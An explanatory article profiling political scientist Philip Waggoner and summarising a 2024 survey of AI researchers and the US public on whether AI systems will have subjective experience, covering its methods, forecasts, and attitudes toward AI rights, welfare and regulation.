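# Philip Waggoner and survey research on beliefs about AI consciousness

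## Who Philip Waggoner is and what he works on

Philip Waggoner is a political scientist and data scientist at Yale University. He studies how people judge algorithms and AI, and has written books on machine learning for social scientists. He and eight co-authors also surveyed people on whether AI systems have, or ever will have, experiences of their own. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) reports the May 2024 responses of 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and 825 US adults. The typical respondent in both groups thought it unlikely that any AI system had such experiences at the time, but more likely than not that one would by 2100.

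Waggoner's part in the survey was mostly statistical. The paper credits him with checking code, analysing data, and writing the preregistration with Noemi Dreksler and Lucius Caviola. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, proposed the idea. Sebo, Dreksler, Caviola, Joshua Lewis and Kate Mays designed the questionnaire, with help from the philosopher David Chalmers. All nine authors discussed the concepts and methods, but Waggoner had less to do with the wording of the questions than the others did. The survey records respondents' beliefs, which are not evidence that any AI system is conscious and do not reveal Waggoner's own opinion.

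### Career

Waggoner studied legislatures before he worked on AI. Before his doctorate, he worked for the town of Milliken, Colorado, partly as a court clerk, and then spent half of 2014 as a policy analyst in the minority office of the Colorado House of Representatives. In his 2017 CV, he gave 2018 as the expected date of his doctorate in political science at the University of Houston. His dissertation was on bill sponsorship and specialisation in Congress, and his early articles were about letters from members of Congress and about the value of state legislative experience in national elections.

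By 2020 he was at the University of Chicago, where he taught computational social science. He then became Director of Data Science at the polling company YouGov America, according to an undated University of Virginia profile, *Philip Waggoner*. A later Payne Institute profile, also titled *Philip Waggoner*, lists him as a senior research scientist in applied mathematics and statistics at the Colorado School of Mines. He has also been a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford's medical school and a data scientist at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the research organisation Dreksler belongs to.

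Waggoner says he is a Data Architect at Yale's Data Intensive Social Science Center. The centre helps Yale's social scientists find data, set up secure computing and apply for access to restricted records, according to MGHPCC, a university computing consortium in Massachusetts.

### The terms the survey uses

Dreksler and colleagues told respondents that a being has subjective experience if it can experience the world from one particular point of view. Their examples were perceptions, such as seeing and hearing, and feelings, such as pleasure and pain. If a system has subjective experience, there is something it is like to be that system. The philosopher Thomas Nagel made that phrase famous in 1974 when he asked what it is like to be a bat. A thermostat registers that a room is cold, but it is usually thought not to feel the cold.

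In the survey, consciousness means the capacity for subjective experience. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experience that feels good or bad. A creature that saw colours and heard sounds without ever enjoying or minding anything would be conscious but not sentient. The survey used "subjective experience" as an umbrella term for both. This keeps the questions simple, but Dreksler and colleagues warn that people may become more sceptical about AI experience when a question stresses pleasure and pain. A respondent who expects AI systems to have subjective experience therefore does not necessarily expect them to suffer.

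A survey experiment, in which researchers randomly give respondents different versions of a text or question, could test that effect. Researchers might ask half of a sample whether an AI system will ever perceive things, and the other half whether it will ever suffer. Because the assignment is random, a difference in answers too large to be luck must come from the wording.

In a preregistration, researchers publicly record their planned analyses before they know the results. This matters in a long questionnaire, where two groups answer dozens of questions and some of the differences between them will look large by chance. The preregistration that Waggoner helped write also required excluding anyone in the public sample who failed an attention check. Twelve of 838 people failed it and one more quit before reaching it, leaving 825. The authors also ran regressions on age, gender, AI use, political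 views and religiosity, but they label these exploratory and do not discuss them in the main text.

Those 825 people are an opt-in sample, meaning that they had signed up to take surveys. Drawing people at random from the whole population is slower and more expensive. The researchers recruited on the platform Prolific and matched their sample to the US population on sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Even with this matching, 60-year-olds who join Prolific may not think about machines the way other 60-year-olds do.

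### Mechanical Turk and the quality of online samples

Waggoner had worked on this kind of doubt as a doctoral student. In 2015 Scott Clifford, Ryan Jewell and Waggoner published "Are Samples Drawn from Mechanical Turk Valid for Research on Political Ideology?" in the journal *Research & Politics*. Mechanical Turk is Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, where many academics recruit subjects. Its workers do not mirror the US population, but that may not matter for some purposes. For example, a sample used to study how liberals differ from conservatives can have too many of either group, as long as the liberals and conservatives in it resemble those outside it.

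All three authors later joined a larger team to write *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis* (Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues, 2020). The team took a fairly favourable view of Mechanical Turk samples, citing the 2015 paper and three others. They wrote that these samples are unrepresentative but more diverse than most convenience samples, and that they tend to reproduce known experimental and observational results, except in studies that require participants to trust the experimenter and in experiments that workers have already seen too often.

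The rest of the 2020 paper is much less reassuring. In the summer of 2018 several researchers noticed a wave of nonsense in their Mechanical Turk data. It came mainly from people outside the United States, though many researchers had suspected bots. These people used virtual private servers, rented remote machines that hide a user's location, to enter surveys meant only for Americans. Kennedy and colleagues checked the internet addresses of 24,930 respondents across 38 surveys. In the summer and autumn of 2018 about 20 per cent of respondents had a foreign address or a hidden location. The share had already passed 15 per cent in April 2015, the year of the ideology paper. Findings about the quality of Mechanical Turk data therefore apply to the pool of workers at one time and can go out of date.

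Some Americans hide their location for privacy or take surveys while abroad, so a suspicious address does not prove that an answer is bad. The team therefore ran a survey on 22 August 2018, which 576 people completed, and included five checks that experienced survey-takers would not easily recognise. One compared the birth year that people chose at the start with the age they typed at the end. For another, they had to pick their own city from a list that also included the country's ten least populated cities.

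Among respondents with ordinary US IP addresses, 2.8 per cent failed at least one check, compared with 23.9 per cent of those using virtual private servers and 32 per cent of those with openly foreign addresses. The last group had only 25 people, so its true rate could be anywhere from 16 to 54 per cent. The server users also did slightly worse than valid respondents on four questions about US politics, averaging 2.3 correct answers against 2.7. They took 135 seconds to answer, compared with 30 for valid respondents, probably because they were looking up the answers.

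The correlation between party identification and self-described ideology was 0.86 among valid respondents (1 would be a perfect match), but only 0.45 among users of virtual private servers. A researcher who failed to remove these users would underestimate how closely Americans' party and ideology are linked.

Careless respondents harm survey experiments in a different way. People who click at random give the same spread of answers whichever version of the text they see, which reduces the measured difference between the two groups. If a fifth of respondents ignore the text, a real difference of ten points appears as eight. Kennedy and colleagues released software that finds suspicious respondents in existing data and a procedure that blocks them at the start of a survey. The rates they reported describe Mechanical Turk and do not carry over to Prolific, which supplied the AI survey's public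 sample.

### Finding patterns without labels

Waggoner's two short books for Cambridge University Press teach unsupervised machine learning. A supervised algorithm learns from cases labeled with the right answer, such as voters whose party is already known, and then predicts the answer for new cases. An unsupervised algorithm has no such labels and looks for structure in the data. *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Clustering in Political and Social Research* (2020) covers clustering, which sorts cases into groups. *Modern Dimension Reduction* (2021) covers methods for replacing many variables with a few.

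In an invented example that illustrates both, four people rate the United Nations (UN) and the National Rifle Association (NRA) from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

| Respondent | UN | NRA | Cluster | Component score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 1 | 1.6 |
| B | 80 | 20 | 1 | 1.2 |
| C | 20 | 90 | 2 | −1.5 |
| D | 10 | 70 | 2 | −1.3 |

The clusters come from k-means, one of six techniques that the Cambridge University Press Bookshop lists for the clustering book. The researcher chooses the number of groups, k, and the algorithm picks k starting points. It assigns each respondent to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its members, and repeats these two steps until nobody changes group. Suppose k is 2 and the starting points are respondents A and B. C and D both join B, who is slightly nearer than A. The group averages are then (90, 10) for A alone and about (37,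 60) for the other three. B is now closer to A's average than to that of its own group, so it switches. The averages become (85, 15) and (15, 80), and nobody changes group again.

The algorithm used no party labels. A researcher might look at the result and call the groups liberal and conservative, but those names would be the researcher's interpretation. The researcher also chose to look for two groups, and the algorithm would have returned three if k had been set to 3.

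The last column comes from principal components analysis, the oldest method in *Modern Dimension Reduction*. It merges questions where k-means groups people, and it does so by building a new score from the old ratings:

C₁ = β₁₁X₁ + β₂₁X₂ + … + βₚ₁Xₚ

Each X is a rating, rescaled so that all ratings have the same average and spread, and each β is a weight. The method finds the weights that make the scores vary as much as possible across respondents, given that the squared weights must add up to 1. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. In the example, the weights are 0.71 for the UN and −0.71 for the NRA, and the single score retains 98 per cent of the variation in the two ratings. Most of the missing 2 per cent comes from D being colder than C towards both organisations, which the score cannot show.

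Waggoner works with 35 ratings of this kind from 3,165 respondents to the 2019 pilot study of the American National Election Studies, an academic survey programme. This sample was opt-in too. He leaves party affiliation out of the calculations and uses it only afterwards to colour the points on his plots, where he expects Democrats to be separate from everyone else. He calls the ratings apolitical, although seven of the 35 are of politicians such as Donald Trump and Barack Obama. A partisan split in those data would be reassuring about the method but would reveal little new about voters. People who felt warmly towards Japan also tended to feel warmly towards almost everything else on the list except Trump, which Waggoner finds "interesting and confusing" and does not try to explain. It may only mean that some people give high ratings to everything.

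The book includes hundreds of lines of code in R, a free programming language for statistics. Where he can, Waggoner writes in the "tidy" style, which links each step to the next with a symbol read as "then", so a script reads roughly like a list of instructions. He also wrote an R textbook with the political scientist Ryan Kennedy, which he dates to 2021.

Waggoner recommends unsupervised methods when a researcher has no clear outcome to predict, or no firm expectations about what the data will show. He argues that relying on theory has its own risk, because the theory may be wrong. He also cautions that each unsupervised technique defines similarity differently and can give a different picture of the same data, and that no formal rule determines how many components to keep. He advises researchers to run several versions, justify each choice and treat the results as exploratory.

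Even preparing the data involves choices of this sort. About half of his respondents had no rating for "immigrants", and he filled each gap with the average rating of similar respondents. The mean barely changed, from 68.3 to 67.5. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, fell from 26.7 to 23.7, as expected, because averages vary less than individual ratings.

He is also careful about causes. Factor analysis, an older technique that he leaves out of the book, assumes that a hidden trait produces people's answers. Principal components analysis instead computes a component from the answers and assumes nothing about what produced them. If answers about AI pain, AI rights and AI regulation rose and fell together in a survey, a component could summarise that pattern in one number per respondent, but it could not establish that a single attitude towards machines had produced all three.

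## How the survey was done and what respondents forecast

Dreksler and colleagues collected responses between 8 and 30 May 2024. They emailed people who had published at leading AI venues in 2022, and 9,407 invitations got through. The team kept the topic out of the emails and paid participants $50. The response rate was 6.2 per cent, or 582 researchers.

A response rate of 6 per cent leaves room for bias, since the other 94 per cent may think differently. Hiding the topic deals with the most obvious risk, that people with strong opinions about conscious machines would be the most likely to reply, but it doesn't account for people who gave up once they saw the questions. Only 520 of the 582 respondents answered the question about the chance that AI systems will never have subjective experience, and the views of the other 62 are unknown. The authors acknowledge that the results of online surveys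 may not generalise.

The researchers who replied were mostly young academics. Among those who gave their details, 78 per cent worked or studied at a university, 68 per cent were 35 or younger and 85 per cent were men. PhD students made up 42 per cent of those who stated an academic position. Less than a fifth of the sample worked in industry, so the results are a poor guide to opinion at the companies that build the largest models. Dreksler and colleagues concede that technical researchers may know little about the philosophy and science of consciousness. They surveyed this group because the public and policymakers may give its opinions particular weight.

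The researchers did not match the public sample from Prolific to the population on education, and at least 52 per cent of those who described their schooling had a university degree. The first version of the paper, posted in June 2025, called this sample nationally representative and gave its size as 838 instead of 825, because it included the 13 people who did not pass the attention check. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which proposes a measure of how prepared countries are for sentient AI, gives the older number.

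New York University's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy and two grant-makers, Longview Philanthropy and the Long Term Future Fund, funded the survey. Sebo, who proposed the survey and works at the same university, has argued elsewhere that people should give near-future AI systems some moral consideration as a precaution. The authors declare no financial or other competing interests, though a reader might count a published position on AI welfare as one. Such a position would be most likely to influence which questions the team asked and how they phrased them. Readers can check for this because the authors published the wording of the questions they report.

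### The forecasts

Each respondent saw one of two forms of the forecasting question. In the fixed-date form, respondents gave the chance that an AI system with subjective experience will exist in a given year, such as 2034. In the fixed-probability form, they gave the year by which the chance of such a system existing will reach a given level, such as 50 per cent. Both groups then gave the chance that such a system will never exist. The table shows the median answers, with the range of the middle half of answers in brackets.

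| Question | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in 2024 | 1% (0–10%) | 5% (0–25%) |
| Chance in 2034 | 25% (5–60%) | 30% (6.5–60%) |
| Chance in 2100 | 70% (30–95%) | 60% (24–95%) |
| Year for a 10% chance | 2030 (2027–2050) | 2030 (2027–2046) |
| Year for a 50% chance | 2050 (2034–2100) | 2050 (2034–2100) |
| Year for a 90% chance | 2100 (2050–2175) | 2075 (2040–2150) |
| Chance of never | 10% (1–50%) | 25% (3–70%) |

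Answers varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the researchers put the chance for 2034 at 5 per cent or lower, and another quarter put it at 60 per cent or higher. Their mean for 2024 was 12 per cent, far above the median of 1 per cent, because a minority gave high numbers. Respondents were not very confident in their answers, with median ratings of 51 for researchers and 52 for the public on a scale from 0 to 100.

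Comparing two groups on many questions can produce gaps by chance, so the authors applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction to keep the risk of even one false alarm below 5 per cent. The correction multiplies the smallest p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large if the groups really agreed) by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. After this correction, none of the timing forecasts differed significantly between researchers and the public.

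The public's average year for a 50 per cent chance was 2179, compared with 2101 for researchers. The p-value for this gap was 0.005 before correction and 0.2 after it, which does not prove that the two groups agree. A few people who typed very distant years had a large effect on the averages, and the medians were identical. The groups differed more clearly over "never", where the public's average was 37 per cent and the researchers' was 29, a gap that remained clearly significant after correction.

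People who saw the fixed-date questions also guessed what others would say about 2034. The typical guess was too high in every case. Researchers expected a median of 50 per cent from their own colleagues, twice the actual figure, so they may overestimate how convinced their field is.

Among researchers, heavier users of generative AI expected AI to have subjective experience sooner. Those who used it more than once a day gave a median year of 2043 for a 50% chance, compared with 2088 for the 27 who had tried it once or twice and stopped. This result comes from the exploratory regressions, and it could mean that using AI changes people's expectations or that enthusiasts use it more.

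### How the form of the question changed the answers

To compare the two forms, the authors turned each person's three answers into a curve with a probability for every year. The preregistration that Waggoner helped write listed several standard curves, including the Weibull, gamma and log-normal. Each has two adjustable numbers, usually too few to match all three answers.

The median researcher answered 2030 for a 10 per cent chance, 2050 for 50 per cent and 2100 for 90 per cent. Counting from 2024, the waits are 6, 26 and 76 years. On a log-normal curve, the wait grows by the same factor from 10 to 50 per cent as from 50 to 90 per cent. Going from 6 years to 26 is a factor of 4.33, so a curve that fits the first two answers reaches 90 per cent after 26 × 4.33 ≈ 113 years, in 2137 rather than 2100.

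Letting the curve start at any date adds a third adjustable number. If it starts a little over seven years earlier, the waits become 13.3, 33.3 and 83.3 years. Each wait is 2.5 times the one before, and the curve passes through all three answers.

This "shifted log-normal" was the last of four types of curve that the authors tried on each person. They began with the metalog, a very flexible curve, and moved on only if it missed. For most types, a curve passed if it came within one year of every answer. The metalog worked for 812 people and the other types for another 302. Nothing worked for 109 people, about 9 per cent, and the authors left them out of this part of the analysis. They then took the median of the individual curves at each year. With researchers and the public combined, the results were:

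| By year | Fixed-date question | Fixed-probability question |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 24% | 10% |
| 2034 | 30% | 14% |
| 2050 | 50% | 50% |
| 2100 | 70% | 94% |

Both forms gave a 50 per cent chance by about 2050, but their results were quite different for earlier and later years. The fixed-probability results alone would suggest that people doubted AI systems would have subjective experience within ten years but were nearly certain they would by the end of the century. The authors tested whether the two forms gave different dates for a 50 per cent chance and found no significant difference (p = 0.59). But the curves cross almost exactly at 50 per cent, so the test could not have detected the gaps on either side.

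The lack of a "never" option probably explains much of the gap in 2100. A person who sees a 40 per cent chance that AI systems will never have subjective experience cannot name a year when the chance of it will reach 90 per cent. The fixed-probability form still required a year. Respondents could enter a distant one, but the authors excluded years from 9999 onwards. That exclusion cannot have removed many answers at 90 per cent, since there were only seven fewer usable answers at that level than at 10 per cent.

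Dreksler and colleagues consider the fixed-date results more reliable for this reason, so 70 per cent is a better summary for 2100 than 94 per cent. The missing option does not explain why the fixed-probability form gave lower chances for 2034. People who have to supply a percentage may choose one closer to the middle of the scale, which would raise low probabilities and lower high ones, but the survey did not test this.

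Changing the method after seeing the data can let authors choose the result they prefer. Here the authors list their departures from the plan, and the arithmetic above supports their complaint that the planned curves were too rigid. The medians in the first table do not depend on the curves. Outsiders cannot yet try other curves because the authors are withholding the data and code until a journal publishes the paper. Even then, the authors will remove the demographic details of the researchers they surveyed because they promised them anonymity, so nobody else will be able to reproduce the regressions on those researchers' age, gender and politics.

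### How much depends on the words

At the start of the questionnaire, about a third of each group ticked which of eight capacities a being needs to be conscious. Only 53 per cent of these researchers and 51 per cent of these members of the public ticked subjective experience, which many philosophers equate with consciousness. Many more of the public ticked self-awareness (88 per cent) and perception (87 per cent). The authors suggest that respondents may use the words differently from philosophers, that the one-line definitions may not have conveyed the idea, or that people did not think hard about them. The forecasting questions came with the longer definition, which respondents could see again by hovering over the term.

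Before they saw that longer definition, respondents also chose the earliest year in which an AI system would be more likely than not to have subjective experience. Their options were 2024, 2034, "2100 or later" and "never". Some 59 per cent of researchers and 54 per cent of the public chose 2024 or 2034. Yet later in the questionnaire, the median chance given for 2034 was only 25 per cent among researchers and 30 per cent among the public. The limited options must explain some of this inconsistency, since a person with 2045 in mind had to choose between 2034 and "2100 or later". The rest suggests that many respondents were forming their views as they answered, which the authors list as a limitation.

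On that early question, 52 per cent of the public said AI systems would never have emotions, but only 24 per cent said they would never have subjective experience. Among researchers, the figures were 26 and 12 per cent.

At the end of the survey, 254 researchers answered questions about "suffering sentient AI systems". A third said such systems could never become a reality. The median estimate of the chance that they would exist by 2100 was 40 per cent, with the middle half of answers between 10 and 70 per cent. Earlier in the survey, the median estimate for AI systems with subjective experience was 70 per cent.

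Some drop makes sense, because a system might perceive things without being able to suffer. But the main definition had already given pain as an example, so the emphasis on suffering may also have made people more doubtful. The authors did not randomly assign the two wordings, so the results can't show how much of the 30-point difference comes from each cause.

### Recognising subjective experience

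Respondents were only modestly confident that people could recognise subjective experience in an AI system that had it. The median estimate of that chance was 60 per cent among both researchers and the public. The middle half of answers ranged from 30 to 80 per cent for researchers and from 40 to 80 per cent for the public.

About three-quarters of each group rated the views of technical AI researchers as very or extremely important in deciding whether a system has subjective experience, and nearly as many said the same of neuroscientists and psychologists. The groups differed more over the system's own statements, which 48 per cent of the public rated as very or extremely important, compared with 34 per cent of researchers. Researchers may be warier because a chatbot trained on human writing can talk about feelings whether or not it has any.

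The authors also listed 13 tasks and asked respondents which ones an AI system would need subjective experience to do as well as a skilled human. For six of the tasks, the table shows the share of respondents who said subjective experience would be needed.

| Task | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Serve as a therapist | 68% | 43% |
| Act as a fair judge | 61% | 33% |
| Write a book that captures the human condition | 56% | 34% |
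| Develop an important scientific theory | 31% | 25% |
| Write a best-selling novel | 26% | 16% |
| Accumulate vast wealth | 20% | 10% |

There was no task that a majority of researchers thought required subjective experience. The public's answers depended less on how hard a task was than on whether it seemed to require feeling. More than twice as many people thought writing a moving book required subjective experience as thought writing a best-seller did, and fewer than a third thought a scientific breakthrough required it. After the correction, the differences between the groups were still statistically significant for 11 of the 13 tasks, all but the scientific theory and a blockbuster film.

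The answers about therapy can be read in more than one way. Some people may believe that an unfeeling system could never help patients as well as a human does. If an AI therapist got equally good results, they would have a reason to think it had experiences. Others may think that comfort from an unfeeling machine is not really therapy, so good results would not change their minds.

### Other surveys and forecasts

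Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, report much earlier forecasts from the AIMS survey, which drew 3,500 responses from nationally representative US samples in 2021 and 2023. The median forecast in 2023 was that sentient AI would arrive in five years, or around 2028. The public in the 2024 survey forecast an even chance by 2050. The surveys were only about a year apart, so a change in opinion is unlikely to explain the two-decade gap.

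How respondents understood the word "sentient" may explain more of it. In the strict sense, sentience is narrower than subjective experience and should arrive later, if at all. But when Dreksler and colleagues asked part of their public sample what sentience requires, 83 per cent ticked self-awareness, 77 per cent perception and only 49 per cent subjective experience. If the AIMS respondents understood the word the same way, many of them may have been forecasting a machine that is aware of itself and its surroundings but does not necessarily feel anything.

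The surveys' results are more similar for the present. One in five AIMS respondents in 2023 thought some AI systems were already sentient, and 18 per cent of public respondents in 2024 chose that year in the early question about subjective experience.

Specialists gave forecasts close to those of the AI researchers. Caviola and Saad, in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), surveyed 67 people with expertise in digital minds, AI, forecasting or philosophy. Their median estimates of the chance that digital minds would exist were 20 per cent by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100. The AI researchers' fixed-date curves give 22, 49 and 71 per cent for the same years.

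This match is less impressive than it looks because the two projects share people. Caviola worked on both, Chalmers was one of the 67 experts, and Caviola and Saad thank Dreksler, Sebo and Carter Allen, who also co-wrote the 2024 survey, for their comments. People who specialise in digital minds may also be more inclined than most to think them possible. The experts' median estimate of the chance that digital minds are possible in principle was 90 per cent.

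Philosophers were more divided in a 2020 survey that Chalmers ran with David Bourget. Thirty-nine per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that future AI systems could be conscious, and 27 per cent rejected or leaned against it. That question did not cover when this might happen.

*The Sentience Readiness Index* cites the 2024 survey and the forecasts by Caviola and Saad as expert opinion that makes preparation more urgent. It gives the 2024 result as a 25 to 30 per cent chance by 2034, but the 30 per cent is the public's median, not the experts'. Dreksler and colleagues recommend using the forecasts mainly to understand current attitudes, because neither group they surveyed is necessarily good at predicting when AI systems will gain mental capacities.

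Such close agreement between the two groups is unusual in research on opinions about AI. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), a newer survey of the public and AI practitioners that also covers consciousness, describes practitioners as generally optimistic and the public as pessimistic. It cites a Pew Research Center survey of more than 5,000 US adults and 1,000 US-based experts who had published on AI, in which the experts were significantly more optimistic about AI's effects on medical care, the economy and education. Those questions were about whether AI will do good, whereas a person can expect AI systems to have subjective experience by 2050 and still dread it.

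## What respondents said about rights, welfare and regulation

Dreksler and colleagues asked respondents to assume they were confident that an AI system had subjective experience, and to say what it should be entitled to. Respondents who agreed that it should have legal protection did not necessarily want to protect the chatbots of 2024, and people who doubted that machines would ever feel anything could still agree.

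In a separate question, respondents said how confident they would need to be before granting a system at least some moral consideration, which means treating it as mattering for its own sake. The median was 65 per cent for researchers and 67 per cent for the public. The middle half of answers ran from 39 to 80 per cent among researchers and from 40 to 83 per cent among the public. Dreksler and colleagues take this to mean that most people do not require certainty. The threshold is still high, because taken literally, the typical respondent would give no consideration to a system with an even chance of having experiences, although most drivers would swerve around a sack with the same chance of containing a live cat. Some respondents may have been stating how much evidence would convince them, rather than how much risk they would accept.

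Respondents also rated how much each of eight capacities contributes to deserving moral consideration, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (a great deal). Researchers and the public both gave subjective experience an average of 2.65. Both groups rated emotions, the capacity for pleasure and pain, and self-awareness higher, with averages among researchers of 2.96, 2.93 and 2.90. The groups disagreed most about intelligence and perception. Intelligence averaged 1.58 among researchers and 2.35 among the public. Emotions, pleasure and pain, which respondents rated among the most important capacities, are also among those they most often said AI systems would never have. Forty-seven per cent of the public said this about pleasure and pain.

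### Duties, protections and rights

The table shows the share of each group that somewhat or strongly agreed with eight statements about an AI system with subjective experience.

| The system should... | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all other beings well | 81% | 85% |
| Be held accountable for its actions | 74% | 77% |
| Have legal protection from harm and mistreatment | 57% | 48% |
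| Be cared for and protected like a pet | 48% | 55% |
| Be respected and treated the same as people | 43% | 49% |
| Have "computing rights", such as updates and energy | 35% | 49% |
| Have some civil and political rights, such as voting | 29% | 36% |
| Act freely, outside the control of others | 29% | 33% |

Respondents supported duties most, protections next, and autonomy and civil rights least. More than half of each group rejected autonomy. A ninth statement, that the system should behave with integrity, honesty and fairness, fits this pattern. Seventy-one per cent of researchers agreed with it, and the public agreed slightly more strongly on average.

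This is nearly the reverse of how people treat animals and small children, who have protections but few duties. Self-interest may explain some of it, because a duty to behave well protects the humans around the system, while a right to act freely could endanger them. Many respondents might want honesty even from a machine that felt nothing. The survey had no matching questions about the duties of AI systems without subjective experience, so it is unclear whether subjective experience affects the duties people would impose.

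Only about 230 researchers and 340 members of the public rated each of the nine statements, as one would expect if each person saw four of them. Among researchers, 57 per cent favoured legal protection, compared with 48 per cent of the public. The usual 95 per cent margin of error is 6.4 percentage points either way for researchers (1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43 / 230) ≈ 0.064) and 5.3 points for the public. The gap between the two groups is 8.6 points before rounding, with a margin of 8.3, so it only just differs from zero. After correction for the number of comparisons, the difference in average answers on legal protection is not significant. Only the difference on computing rights remains significant, and only narrowly (p = 0.048). The margins of error also assume random sampling, but neither sample was random, so the true uncertainty is larger.

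### Welfare compared with animals and companies

Nearly everyone answered a broader question about whether society should protect the welfare of various groups for their own sake, so the results are more precise, with margins of error of about four points.

| Group | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 98% | 96% |
| Animals | 91% | 91% |
| The environment | 90% | 91% |
| Business corporations and organisations | 47% | 49% |
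| AI systems with subjective experience | 46% | 43% |
| AI systems without subjective experience | 12% | 22% |

Stipulating that AI systems had subjective experience raised support by 34 points among researchers and 21 among the public. But this brought support only to about the level for companies, which have no feelings. If people cared only about the capacity to feel, support for AI systems that had it should be much closer to support for animals. Respondents may have found it hard to accept that the system really felt something, or they may care about whether something is alive or how familiar it is.

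The definition of welfare complicates the comparison. Dreksler and colleagues defined protecting welfare as protecting a group's "rights, interests, and/or well-being", and companies have rights and interests. Martínez and Winter (2021), in *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, used a similarly broad definition when they asked laypeople how far the law does and should protect sentient AI. Legal specialists have been no keener than the public to protect it. Dreksler and colleagues cite surveys in which legal academics wanted less protection for sentient AI than for any other group they considered.

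In both 2024 samples, people further to the political right were less likely to support protecting the welfare of AI systems with subjective experience. Among the public, frequent users of generative AI were more likely to support it. These results come from the exploratory regressions, which the authors did not correct for the number of tests.

### Safeguards, regulation and bans

Each respondent rated a random seven of the 14 governance statements, so each percentage below comes from about 265 researchers or 385 members of the public. All 14 statements concern AI systems with subjective experience.

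| Statement | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should implement safeguards now | 68% | 85% |
| Developers should implement safeguards only once such systems exist or soon will | 50% | 60% |
| Developers should never build such systems | 17% | 41% |
| Developers should actively try to build them | 41% | 27% |
| Governments should pass regulation now | 41% | 66% |
| Governments should ban them | 15% | 31% |
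| Governments should never regulate them | 11% | 13% |
| They would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI systems | 46% | 59% |

The public was more cautious than the researchers on most of these statements. Two-thirds of researchers opposed a government ban, compared with 41 per cent of the public. Another 31 per cent of the public favoured a ban, and the rest were neutral or unsure. More of the public wanted developers never to build such systems than wanted governments to ban them. Some people may think building them is wrong but not trust governments to enforce a ban, or doubt that a ban would work.

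The statements in the first two rows of the table contradict each other, because the second included the words "but not before". Nobody can consistently agree with both, yet the shares of the public who agreed with each add up to 144 per cent. Since the statements were assigned at random, at least 44 per cent of the public would have agreed with both if they had seen both. Among researchers the minimum is 18 per cent. Many people probably read the second statement as another chance to support safeguards and missed the restriction. The 85 per cent figure is good evidence that people like the idea of safeguards, but weaker evidence that they had thought about the timing.

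It is also unclear whom they wanted to protect. The statement referred to "the harms and risks" of developing and deploying such systems, without specifying who might be harmed. Respondents could agree with it out of concern for humans or for the systems themselves. Since 59 per cent of the public thought such systems would be more dangerous to humanity, many may have had human safety in mind. Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot separate these motives.

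### An experiment on safeguards for the AI system

One part of the survey did specify an AI model as the victim. Respondents imagined working at a tech company in 2034. In the scenario, they had used the company's largest AI model, talked to the engineers and done their own research, and had come to believe that the model might have subjective experience. They then rated their support for the project from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

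Dreksler and colleagues randomly gave each person one of three versions. The control version had no further details. In the second, the company had no safeguards or norms to make negative or painful experiences less likely for the AI system, while in the third it did. Excluding "I don't know" answers, between 153 and 240 people in each group rated each version. The table shows their average support.

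| Version | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| No safeguards | −0.60 | −0.70 |
| Safeguards | 0.54 | 0.25 |

With the two groups combined, stating that there were no safeguards lowered support by about 0.9 points compared with the control. Stating that there were safeguards did not raise support significantly. Among researchers, 54 per cent supported the project in the control version, 22 per cent when it had no safeguards and 56 per cent when it had them. Among the public, the figures were 42, 21 and 48 per cent.

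The public's average rose by 0.21 points when the text mentioned safeguards, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.12, so chance could easily account for it.

Respondents may have assumed in the control version that a large company would already have safeguards, so confirming it added little. The third version may also have reassured people while raising the idea of a machine in pain, with the two effects cancelling out. A fourth version that mentioned possible pain but not safeguards would help separate these explanations.

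This is the survey's best evidence that people care about what happens to the AI system itself, because the text mentioned its pain and the assignment was random. It isn't conclusive, because some respondents may have opposed the project out of concern that a company that ignores its model's suffering might also be careless about its customers. Respondents also had nothing at stake in supporting or opposing an imaginary project, and the authors warn that survey answers may not reflect what people would do.

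### How other polls compare

The Sentience Institute, which runs the AIMS survey, reports much stronger support for bans. In 2023, 70 per cent of its US respondents supported a global ban on developing sentience in robots and AIs, compared with the 31 per cent of the public who wanted a government ban in 2024. Neutral answers cannot account for the whole gap, because support in the 2024 survey would have been only 59 per cent even if everyone who was neutral or unsure had supported a ban.

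Wording may explain some of the rest. The AIMS question asked about "sentience", which most of those asked in the 2024 public sample thought required self-awareness, and a self-aware machine may sound more threatening than one with a point of view. AIMS respondents also supported other bans, with 72 per cent in favour of a global ban on robot-human hybrids and 63 per cent in favour of one on general AI smarter than humans. When asked whether they supported government regulation to slow AI development, 71 per cent said they did, but when the question asked about opposition instead, 37 per cent opposed it. Those figures add up to 108 per cent, so the direction of the question must have changed some answers.

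The surveys' results are closer on welfare. In the AIMS survey, 43 per cent supported welfare standards for robots and AIs. The same share of the public in 2024 wanted to protect the welfare of AI systems with subjective experience. A larger share, 68 per cent, agreed that people must not cause unnecessary suffering to large language models that develop the capacity to suffer.

*Beyond Mimicry* (2025), a paper on whether language models have coherent preferences, cites AIMS results as a sign of growing recognition that AI may have moral status. One of those results is that 69 per cent of respondents supported banning sentient AI. This is weak evidence for the claim, because people may want a ban to protect the machines, to protect themselves, or because they dislike advanced AI in general.

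Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* gives September 2025 results for 353 people who had used AI for mental health or emotional support. Thirty-eight per cent said some very advanced AIs should have limited rights, 8 per cent said advanced AIs should eventually have rights similar to humans', 34 per cent said no AI should have legal rights, and 20 per cent were unsure. These people may be more sympathetic to AI than Americans in general, since frequent users in the 2024 survey were more likely to favour legal protection.

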